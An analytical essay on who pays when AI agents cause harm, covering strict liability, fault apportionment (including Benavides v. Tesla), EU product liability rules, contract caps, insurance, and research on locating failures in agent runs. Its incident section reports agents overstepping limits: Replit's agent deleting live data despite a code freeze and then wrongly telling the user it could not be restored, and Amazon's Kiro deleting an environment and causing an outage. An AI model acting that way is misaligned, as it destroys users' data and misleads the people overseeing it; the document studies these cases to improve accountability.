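PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists Peter Welch and Angus King among the senators who joined as co-sponsors of the AI LEAD Act in March 2026. The act was still a bill in late August. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

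A broader Senate draft from March 2026 has a similar division between developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that the draft's definition of harm includes financial harm. Such a rule might cover the refund shop's loss, which the European directive excludes.

### Strict liability for agents

Some people want to go beyond product liability and make developers pay even without a defect. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would do this for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The bill compares these systems to ultra-hazardous activities, for which the law already imposes strict liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as Roll Call's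 *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Hawley told the same hearing that agents are "a product", but he was promoting a fault-based bill that would punish reckless design and deployment.

The institute's main argument for strict liability is that victims cannot prove a defect or carelessness when the developer holds the records of design, training and safety decisions. It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can neither test nor fix the model. Members of IMDA's working group thought strict liability would also spare victims a technical dispute over which company was at fault and encourage developers to narrow what their products can do.

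Other members had doubts about strict liability, which the law has usually reserved for dangerous activities or for products with a limited scope, whereas an agent's harms could spread widely and unpredictably. Companies might stay out of useful markets if they could not estimate their potential liability. The group also disagreed over a comparison with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the rule from that case, a person who brings something dangerous onto their land can be strictly liable if it escapes. The analogy to an agent escaping its limits is appealing, but some members did not accept that agents are dangerous things in this sense.

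Strict liability gives developers a reason to be careful, because careful companies cause fewer losses and therefore pay less. This makes another objection weak, namely that strict liability removes the incentive for care by treating careful and careless developers alike. In the refund example, a cap costing about 12,500 prevented about 461,000 in losses. A system provider that had to compensate the shops for every overpayment would build the cap to save money, whether or not a court would have considered it careless to leave it out.

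The objection is stronger for users, who might leave powerful tokens unsecured if someone else always paid. A rule that reduces compensation when the injured person was at fault would help, and the European directive allows this. Such a rule would not deter a user whose carelessness injures only other people.

The argument about evidence is convincing, but it does not require dropping the defect requirement. Disclosure and presumptions like those in Articles 9 and 10 address much of the problem, and the working group considered presumptions as an alternative. It also discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. Full strict liability is easiest to justify for outsiders who suffer severe harm, since they never chose to deal with the agent and could not have protected themselves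 by contract.

Who is liable matters as much as which liability rule applies. If the law made only model developers strictly liable, they would have to insure against every missing minimum in products they had never seen, and the heating company would have less reason to set one. The company that builds the finished agent is usually the better defendant because it can see both the model's error rate and what an error could do. This reasoning supports holding the model developer liable only when it also builds or runs the agent, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

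## Dividing the loss among those liable

When several companies are liable for the same damage, a court must decide how much each should pay and what happens if one of them cannot. Suppose a landlord runs the heating agent in an empty flat. The model enters 1 degree instead of 16, a pipe bursts, and water ruins the flat below. The neighbour who owns it loses 100,000.

A court puts 50% of the fault on the heating company, which set no minimum temperature. It puts 30% on the model developer, which hid a known defect in its model, and 20% on the landlord, who ignored several low-temperature alerts. The heating company then goes bankrupt without insurance.

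### Who bears a missing share

Courts in most American states set percentages like these under a rule called *comparative fault*, and they can assign a percentage to the injured person too. If the neighbour had heard the water and waited a day before calling anyone, a court might assign them 10% and reduce their compensation to 90,000. In a *pure* system, even a claimant who is 60% at fault recovers 40% of their loss. Most states use a *modified* system, in which a claimant who is mainly at fault recovers nothing. This neighbour did nothing wrong, so the only obstacle to full compensation is the missing 50,000.

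Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. The neighbour collects 30,000 from the developer and 20,000 from the landlord, and bears the bankrupt company's half of the loss. Under *joint and several liability*, the neighbour can collect the whole 100,000 from any one defendant. That defendant can then claim *contribution* from the others, meaning the shares they should have paid. A claim against a bankrupt company is usually worth little, so the defendant who paid bears the unrecovered amount unless the law divides it among the solvent defendants in proportion to their shares.

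| Rule | Neighbour receives | Developer finally pays | Landlord finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint and several, neighbour collects from the developer | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint and several, neighbour collects from the landlord | 100,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share spread | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

Some states mix the rules. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if its share exceeds 50%. Nobody's share does in this example, so the neighbour would again bear the shortfall.

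Joint and several liability spares the neighbour, who had no share in the fault, a loss of 50,000. It is usually criticised because a party with a small share can end up paying for everyone, as the landlord might pay 70,000 for ignoring some alerts. But each defendant's fault was a but-for cause of the whole flood, so none of them is paying for damage it had no part in. Spreading the missing share is the best of these rules for an outsider's loss, because the result does not depend on which defendant the neighbour pursued.

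When an agent is involved, several liability also requires the neighbour to find and sue every company in the chain, some of them perhaps abroad, and a court has to settle the percentages before anyone knows how much the neighbour will get. With joint liability, the neighbour can collect the full amount from one company and repair the flat before the companies settle the percentages among themselves.

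### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which made the automated system he was using. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it, and drove through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. His car hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

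The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the compensatory award was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's 33% share, so the jury must have valued the harm at about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

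McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him a share (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Florida had largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability in 2006, so the plaintiffs could not collect his $86 million from Tesla. For his share, they received only what he had paid them in the settlement. The same article reports that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. With the same percentages, a driver suing Tesla would have recovered nothing in most states.

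Each side's case depended on who had control, but over different periods. After the trial, Tesla (2025) emphasised the last minute. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, which would have held the car to 45 miles an hour on that road. Tesla argued that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" McGee had also admitted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have seen this one if he had looked up. The plaintiffs accepted that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the final five seconds.

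The plaintiffs emphasised what Tesla had decided beforehand. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out their evidence. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee engage it on a two-lane country road. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switched the feature off because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this and did little about it. On the night of the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake.

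Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash by braking for an SUV parked side-on beyond the end of the road. That is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the complaint about where Autopilot would engage, since the plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac already confined a similar system to suitable roads. On that point Tesla had a better argument about causation, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But they also thought he would probably have paid more attention if he had not trusted it, and McGee testified that he had thought of it as a "copilot".

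Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule that McGee was the only legal cause. She refused, because an injury can have several legal causes and an act can be one of them without being the main one. In February 2026 she rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the company in a July 2026 brief (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*), arguing that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others and will discourage manufacturers from offering any. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to throw out the judgment (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Chamber listed the appeal as pending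 after those briefs.

The percentages may affect the punitive damages too. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages it owes. Its share is $42.6 million, so the cap would be about $128 million and would cut the award by $72 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to any punitive damages when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is unconvincing by itself, because punishment depends on how bad a party's own conduct was, and a company can behave very badly even if its share of responsibility is smaller than the driver's.

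### How far a driver resembles a model

In this case, the driver's role was closer to a model's than Autopilot's was, even though Autopilot is software. Tesla had fixed the rules in advance, including where Autopilot would engage and what happened after a strikeout, while McGee made the choices during the trip. Tesla's manual resembled PocketOS's written safety rules because it stated a limit that no software enforced. The verdict suggests that a jury will hold a template's author liable for failing to enforce a limit when somebody predictably ignores it, even if that person's choice was the more immediate cause.

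McGee's 67% share is much less useful as a guide. McGee was a person who could settle a claim, and the jury could hold him to what he knew about his duties. A model cannot pay, so a court would have to reassign its share to the model developer, the system provider or the deployer, and nothing in *Benavides* indicates which.

McGee also resembles the employee who approves an agent's refunds, since both supervise software that usually works. But McGee needed only to look up, whereas the employee has 30 seconds to check each refund.

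### Article 12 of the European directive

Article 12 of the European Union's product liability directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable under the directive for the same damage. The flooded neighbour could therefore claim the full 100,000 from the model developer if the model was defective, and the developer would bear the bankrupt heating company's share. The landlord only used the agent, so a claim against him would depend on national negligence law.

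Article 13 also bars reducing a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. This is the opposite of the result in *Benavides*. If a European court found a car defective, it would order the manufacturer to compensate an injured bystander in full, even if the driver was mostly to blame, and leave the manufacturer to pursue the driver. The injured person's own fault can still reduce the award.

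A manufacturer that has paid can normally recover from the others under national law, but Article 12 has an exception for small software companies. A manufacturer that builds software into its product has no recourse against the software's maker if two conditions are met:

1. The maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. In EU law, this means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies.
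2. The manufacturer agreed in the contract to waive recourse.

Suppose the heating company is solvent and the fault lies in a scheduling program from a firm of eight people. The heating company can seek to recover the loss from the firm, however small, unless it has waived that right, in which case it bears the whole loss itself. According to the recitals, the exception is meant to support innovation by small software companies, and the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for its components anyway.

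The waiver protects the small firm only from its customer. The neighbour never agreed to it and can still sue the firm directly for the full amount. The exception will also not cover the large companies that train most of the leading models, or a start-up that one of them controls. National law determines whether a large developer can get the same protection by contract.

### How contracts move the loss

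Contracts often change these results before a court calculates any percentages. Companies use *indemnities*, in which one promises to cover claims against the other, and caps, which limit how much one can recover from the other. A contract can also let a company undo its agent's actions. IMDA's working group described a company whose agents buy goods all week while employees review the purchases only at the end of the week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that if the model chooses badly, the supplier loses a sale and the company loses very little.

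In 2025, the standard terms of three large suppliers capped liability in nearly the same way. Anthropic, a model developer, limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents to businesses, and Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, used the same period but counted only fees for the services that gave rise to the claim. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

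The three differed more on responsibility for what happens during use. Anthropic told customers to judge whether the model's outputs suited their purpose and where a person should review them. Salesforce made the customer responsible for its users' compliance with the agreement, a clause that suits employees better than agents. Amazon's terms were the broadest, making the customer responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not, unless Amazon's own breach had caused it. Under such a clause, the customer is responsible for a deletion request carrying its token, whether a person or a model sent it.

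A liability cap can affect who bears the loss more than a court's finding of fault does. Suppose the heating company is solvent after all, pays the neighbour 100,000, and recovers the landlord's 20,000. It then asks the model developer for 30,000. If the cap covers this kind of claim and is set at last year's fees of 6,000, the heating company recovers only 6,000. It therefore bears 74,000 for a 50% share of the fault, while the developer bears 6,000 for a 30% share. The heating company might escape the cap by proving fraud, since the developer hid the defect, but fraud is harder to prove than a defect.

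Some laws restrict such terms. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and lets it exclude liability for other negligently caused losses only if the term is reasonable. A small customer can therefore challenge a harsh cap, though the challenge may cost more than the claim is worth.

None of these caps bind the neighbour because of *privity*, the rule that a contract ordinarily binds and benefits only its parties. For the same reason, the car rental companies that lost their bookings in April could not rely on any promise Railway had made to PocketOS.

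They would probably have trouble suing for negligence too. Under the *economic loss rule*, American courts often refuse to award tort damages for financial loss without injury or property damage. The rule has two main versions. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a buyer cannot recover in tort when a product damages only itself, because the buyer could have bargained for a warranty. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged the propeller of a ship that a company had hired. The Court rejected the company's claim for the lost use of the ship because the damaged property belonged to someone else and the company had lost only money.

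The rental companies were in a similar position to the company that had hired the ship. They might argue that the deleted records were their own property, but courts disagree about whether data is property. The reasoning in *East River* is also weak when applied to a small business that had to accept its supplier's standard terms or go without. When an agent causes financial loss down a chain of contracts, those at the end may be able to claim only against the company they dealt with, which may not be able to pay.

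Insurance could fill such gaps, but some insurers have been withdrawing cover for this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, so a landlord whose policy included that exclusion might have to pay for the flooded flat himself. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its professional and management policies, excluding claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

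Others have begun to sell specialised cover. In 2025, Armilla offered a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. That would help a shop whose agent suddenly got worse after a model update. It might not cover a single wrong refund from an agent that makes one error in 10,000 calls, because that agent is performing as expected.

### Four ways to set the shares

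In the flood example, a court had already chosen the percentages. It could have used any of four standards, which give different results even for the overpaid refund. Suppose the model developer tested its model carefully and published an error rate of one in 10,000. The system provider read this and still left out the cap. The shop could have required an employee to approve large refunds, but didn't. The loss is 4,752, and the shop's share is the part it cannot recover from the others. Contracts and the economic loss rule might prevent any recovery, but they don't affect what a fair division would be.

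| Standard | System provider | Shop | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | 1,584 | 1,584 | 1,584 |
| Degree of fault | 3,564 | 1,188 | 0 |
| Control | 2,376 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Cheapest prevention | 4,752 | 0 | 0 |

The first row comes from a formula, the Shapley value. The rows for fault and control each show one plausible judgement, and another court could choose different numbers.

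*Fault* puts most of the loss on the provider, which knew about the errors and had an easy remedy. The developer pays nothing, since it took care and warned its customers. This standard doesn't settle how to divide the loss when everyone was careful. IMDA's group suggested that it may then be relevant whether the companies that carry the risk also benefit from the agent. Considering this would at least stop a developer from collecting fees on a million calls while the shops bear the loss from every error.

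Dividing the loss by *control* gives the developer a share as well, because only the developer could change the model. The group thought responsibility should generally follow each party's control, access to information and closeness to users. Control is a good guide to who could have done something, but a party can control a component and make no mistakes with it. It is also unclear when control should be measured. In *Benavides*, McGee had more control in the last five seconds and Tesla had more in the years before, so a jury told to divide the loss by control would still have had to decide which period counted.

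*Cheapest prevention* comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to act next time. The Hand formula tests whether one party's precaution was worth its cost, whereas Calabresi's approach compares the parties. Here the provider can prevent the loss most cheaply, because it can spread the cost of one cap over many shops and the developer does not know what each shop owes.

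This standard gives the clearest result here, but the result depends on whether one considers a single trip or many. On a single trip, McGee could have prevented the crash at no cost by watching the road. Across hundreds of thousands of cars, some drivers will always look away, and changing the software may be cheaper than trying to make every driver attentive. Making the provider pay for every error would also leave the shop with no reason to add an approval step.

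The standards diverge differently if the developer behaved badly. Suppose it released a new version that misplaced the decimal point in one amount out of 50, and hid this. The causal shares would still be a third each, but under a fault standard the developer should bear most of the loss. The cheapest-prevention standard becomes ambiguous, because a sentence disclosing the error in the release notes would have cost less than a cap but prevented nothing until somebody acted on it.

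American courts generally combine the first two standards. The Restatement's volume on apportionment lists as factors how risky each party's conduct was, including whether the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. This is the right starting point for a court dividing one past loss, because it treats a developer that disclosed a fault differently from one that hid it. The cost of prevention still matters as evidence of fault. Calabresi's standard is more useful to legislators and to companies writing contracts, who choose a rule for thousands of future errors before they know who will be careless.

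### Paying first and recovering later

Under the pay-first rule that IMDA's group discussed, one party would compensate the victim before the liable parties settle their shares of the loss. The rule builds on a form of strict liability in which the law would name a group of parties, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer, and let the victim claim from any of them. Those parties would then divide the loss through contribution claims, based partly on how much control each had. Because these claims would involve complex technical evidence and could take a long time, the group suggested that the law might name a single first payer. It did not recommend the idea, and warned that choosing that party would be difficult.

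Singapore already has part of this system. Under its Civil Law Act, a party that has paid for damage can claim a contribution from the others who are liable, in an amount the court considers just given each one's responsibility. The proposal would add a known first payer, who would have to pay without proof of fault. This would greatly help someone like the neighbour, who cannot and should not have to work out whether a missing minimum or a faulty model caused the damage.

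The main danger is that whoever pays first will be left bearing the others' shares. If the law required the deployer to pay first, the landlord would pay 100,000 and recover 30,000 from the developer and nothing from the bankrupt heating company, so he would bear 70,000 of the loss although his share is 20%. If a solvent heating company had to pay first, the developer's cap could leave that company bearing 74,000. If the heating company had to pay first but was already bankrupt, the neighbour might get nothing without a right to claim from the others.

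Britain chose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This can work because drivers must have insurance, so an insurer with enough money is nearly always there to pay the victim first. Insurers also handle enough accidents to pursue manufacturers efficiently. Businesses that use AI agents have no comparable duty to insure.

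The idea is therefore worth adopting for injury and property damage to outsiders, with some conditions. The system provider is usually the best first payer, for the same reason it is usually the better defendant under strict liability. It should be required to carry insurance or another guarantee, and the victim should keep the right to sue the others if that fails. Contractual caps should not apply when the provider seeks a large developer's share of an outsider's loss, because the developer's standard terms would then override the court's division. The developer and the deployer should also have to keep their logs and share them with the provider, because a company that has paid 100,000 can recover very little if it cannot prove what went wrong.

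## Incident analysis: finding the failure and what to change

Good records help a company recover money from its suppliers and help people prevent the next failure. *Incident analysis* investigates how a failure happened in order to prevent others. A court that hears about the 4,800 refund has to decide who pays, while an incident analyst has to work out what to change before the agent handles another complaint.

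### Why safety investigators leave out blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages.

People who expect punishment hide what they know. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Blame can also end an inquiry too soon. Once investigators have found a careless person, they may not ask why one careless act was enough to cause an accident.

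The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. He distinguished *active failures*, the errors of people at the scene, from *latent conditions*, weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier. In the refund example, the wrong amount resembles an active failure, while the missing cap and the lack of an approval step are latent conditions. If the shop only replaces the model, both weaknesses remain, and another wrong refund could get through.

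Reason's Swiss cheese model can mislead when the defences depend on each other. PocketOS's backups looked like a separate defence, but they became unavailable along with the volume.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that deals better with such connections. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when every component works as specified. Applied to the refund, her method has roughly four steps:

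1. State the limit that should have held: the agent never refunds more than the shop owes.
2. List the people and components that could have enforced this limit.
3. For each, establish what they could control, what information they had, and why the limit failed there.
4. Change the controls or the flow of information so that the limit holds.

The model developer did not know what the shop owed, and the payment service could check the key but not the amount. The order database contained the right figure, but nobody had connected it to the refund tool. That missing connection was the failure, and the repair is to make the software compare each refund with the order. An analyst searching for a broken component could easily have blamed the model and looked no further.

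### When a blameless report protects the company

A company that investigates itself can abuse this approach. A blameless sentence such as "The process allowed an incorrect amount" could conceal that a manager knew about the errors and refused to pay for a cap. The company's lawyers also have a reason to keep the wording vague, because an injured person may use the report as evidence.

Defenders of blame-free investigation usually say it is meant to protect people who supply information, not companies. A report can leave out an engineer's name and still identify which company controlled the missing safeguard, when that company learned of the danger, and at what level someone decided to go ahead. James Reason argued for a "just culture", which protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. The NTSB disclaimed any assignment of blame in its report on the Uber crash, but the report still damaged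 Uber.

That reply works when an independent body writes the report or can demand the records. It is much weaker when the company writes the report, keeps the logs and chooses what to publish.

### Locating the failure in a run

To repair an agent, someone first has to find where its run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard benchmark for testing whether a language model can do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, one built by hand and the rest generated by a program.

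Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the "decisive error" in each run. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. If a run had several, the experts chose the earliest. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. The best automated accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

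Results have improved a lot since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) used one model to map which steps in the log relied on which earlier ones, and another to follow the map back from the failure. With Claude Opus 5, this method found the exact step in 55.2% of failures in the generated systems and 29.3% in the hand-built system. The same model reading the raw log reached 46.4% and 22.4%, so a better model accounts for much of the progress since 2025. These may not be the highest scores, because the comparison omits *StepFinder* (2026), a small trained model with reported accuracy more than triple that of one prompting method on the hand-built system. Failures seem much easier to locate in runs by a single agent. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), scores for these runs are close to the maximum on a newer version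 of the benchmark.

But these scores measure agreement with human labels, and the labels are less reliable than they look. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked 289 failed runs. They disagreed on which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different views of the right strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

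Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. A particular action put success out of reach in only 66 of them (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, and the failure label marked the point where it stopped. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. Several published methods beat the rule on other data, but a method's high score means little unless it is compared with the rule's score.

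The definition of a decisive error also affects who seems responsible. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to check refunds, and that agent approves the refund of 4,800.

| Whose definition | Step chosen | Result for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The earliest error whose correction would have saved the run | The wrong amount |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | The point where failure became inevitable, including a missed check | The approval |
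| Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights* | The error that best explains the bad outcome | Either, depending on the analyst's judgement |

None of these definitions can identify the missing cap, because a log has no entry for code that nobody wrote. Investigators who only rank the steps of a run will tend to blame the model's choices and overlook the template.

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by examining the workflow's configuration as well as the log. The researchers collected 307 failures, all but 14 from their own runs, across ten workflows on Dify and Coze, platforms on which people build agents by connecting ready-made blocks called *nodes*. Nodes containing a model or an agent were the root cause in over half the cases. In 32% of cases, the failure appeared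 in a different node from the one that caused it, and in more than 10%, the error passed through over 40% of the workflow before the failure appeared.

A model node also contains instructions that a person wrote, so "over half" does not measure the model's share of the fault. Poor prompt design was one of the two most common root causes in the collection. In one example, a travel planner produced an itinerary that did not fit the time available. The failure began in the planning node, which left out travel time. Its instructions did not mention such constraints, so the repair was to improve them.

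Ma and colleagues also found that diagnosis makes repair safer. Without help, an automated team of agents repaired 16.3% of the failures and broke 13.9% of the cases that had worked. When the researchers gave the team each failure's location and root cause, it repaired 66.8% and broke only 2.8%. Finding these automatically is still hard. Rerunning the workflow with a corrected output raised the accuracy of locating failures from 46.3% to 65.8%, but even with the location and a list of possible causes, a model identified the right cause only 45.6% of the time.

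### The agent, the surrounding system, or both

A different approach is to sort failures by source. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, labelled 1,196 failures that programmers had described on the code-sharing site GitHub. They assigned 618 to the agent, 568 to the surrounding system and only 10 to a mixture of the two.

The rules are sensible for sending a problem to the right engineer. A failure belongs to the agent if it invents a wrong argument, and to the surrounding system if the argument is valid but the outside service is down. It is mixed if the service returns garbled data and the agent fails to check it. Two people who independently applied the rules to 150 cases agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

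The tiny number of mixed cases does not show that joint failures are rare. The researchers first used a language model to split each GitHub discussion into fragments with a single fault, then used the mixed label only when neither side was clearly dominant. Under their rules, the 4,800 refund is a wrong argument, so it counts as an agent failure, and the missing cap is not recorded unless someone enters it separately.

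The label on a failure doesn't determine where to fix it either. Li and colleagues closely examined 50 cases and found a visible fix in 17. All ten failures of the surrounding system were fixed outside the agent. Of the seven agent failures, programmers fixed four in the agent itself and three by changing configuration, the framework or the documentation.

### How a label decides the story

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI tool had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system was down for 13 hours.

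Amazon replied on its news site that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

Amazon argued that a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, could cause the same problem with any tool or with a manual action. That is a good reason to count the permissions as a cause, but it does not rule out Kiro's choice as another. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the environment would have survived under the same permissions.

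Calling the outage user error did not move responsibility to another company, because Amazon built the agent, deployed it and employed the engineers. But Amazon also sells Kiro, and if it called an outside customer's outage user error, the customer would probably bear the loss.

Amazon's fix is more informative than the label it gave the incident. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which changes the template and restrains both careless engineers and careless agents. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers had also set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption closely, a possible latent condition that Amazon's statement leaves out. Pressure to use a tool can make people quicker to trust it, although nobody has shown that it did so here.

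The two sides also disagreed over a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened in a different part of Amazon, so the denial was about which division had the problem.

A similar dispute followed in March, after Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal briefing note, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), listed among the contributing factors "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) adds that the internal documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes", but that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to CNBC.

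Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. An incident analyst would record all four contributing factors, because each needs a different fix. Someone should update the wiki, the tool should show how old its sources are, engineers should check advice before acting on it, and the system should limit the effects of a single mistake.

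After Replit's agent deleted live data in July 2025, public attention went mostly to the model. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. It deleted records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, then wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which was wrong.

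The code freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could reach the live database while it was developing the app. Engineers can repair these faults, unlike the agent's "panic". Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases and was working on a planning-only mode. With separate databases, the agent might ignore the same instruction again but could not delete the live data.

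### Records that separate the template from the model's choice

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over Kiro because they could see neither the permissions nor the agent's log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what companies should record so that investigators can settle such disputes. It divides the possible causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools.

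These categories describe the error but are less useful for identifying who caused it. For example, a misunderstood request is a cognitive failure whether the model overlooked a clear instruction or a person wrote an ambiguous one, so dividing accountability requires more specific records.

| Record | What it helps an investigator tell apart |
|---|---|
| Versions of the workflow, tool definitions, standing instructions and model | An old weakness and a recent change by one party |
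| Everything in the model's input at each step | A bad choice and a reasonable choice based on wrong facts |
| The arguments the model proposed and those the software executed | The model's error and an error that code introduced afterwards |
| The permissions in force, and which token the agent used | An action that someone authorised and one that was merely possible |
| The checks that ran, and each approval with what the approver saw and for how long | A real decision by a person and a reflexive click |
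| The state of databases and outside services, and the model's settings | A failure that happens repeatedly and a rare one, by replay |

Companies often keep only the executed argument. In the double-error case, a faulty minimum could also raise a refund to 4,800, so the payment service would have the same record whether the model had proposed 48 or 4,800. Without the proposed argument, investigators can't tell whether the model erred.

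The model's input is just as important. Chen and colleagues tested automated diagnosis on 220 failures with complete records. It found the right step in about 30% of cases, but in 19% without the inputs and 17% without the inputs and system description. Letting the investigating agent rerun the system raised the figure to 33%. Chen and colleagues also judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because those logs contain only what the agents wrote.

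More records do not guarantee a better explanation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without good diagnosis, a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. Better records can reveal such a pattern, but there is no single decisive step to find.

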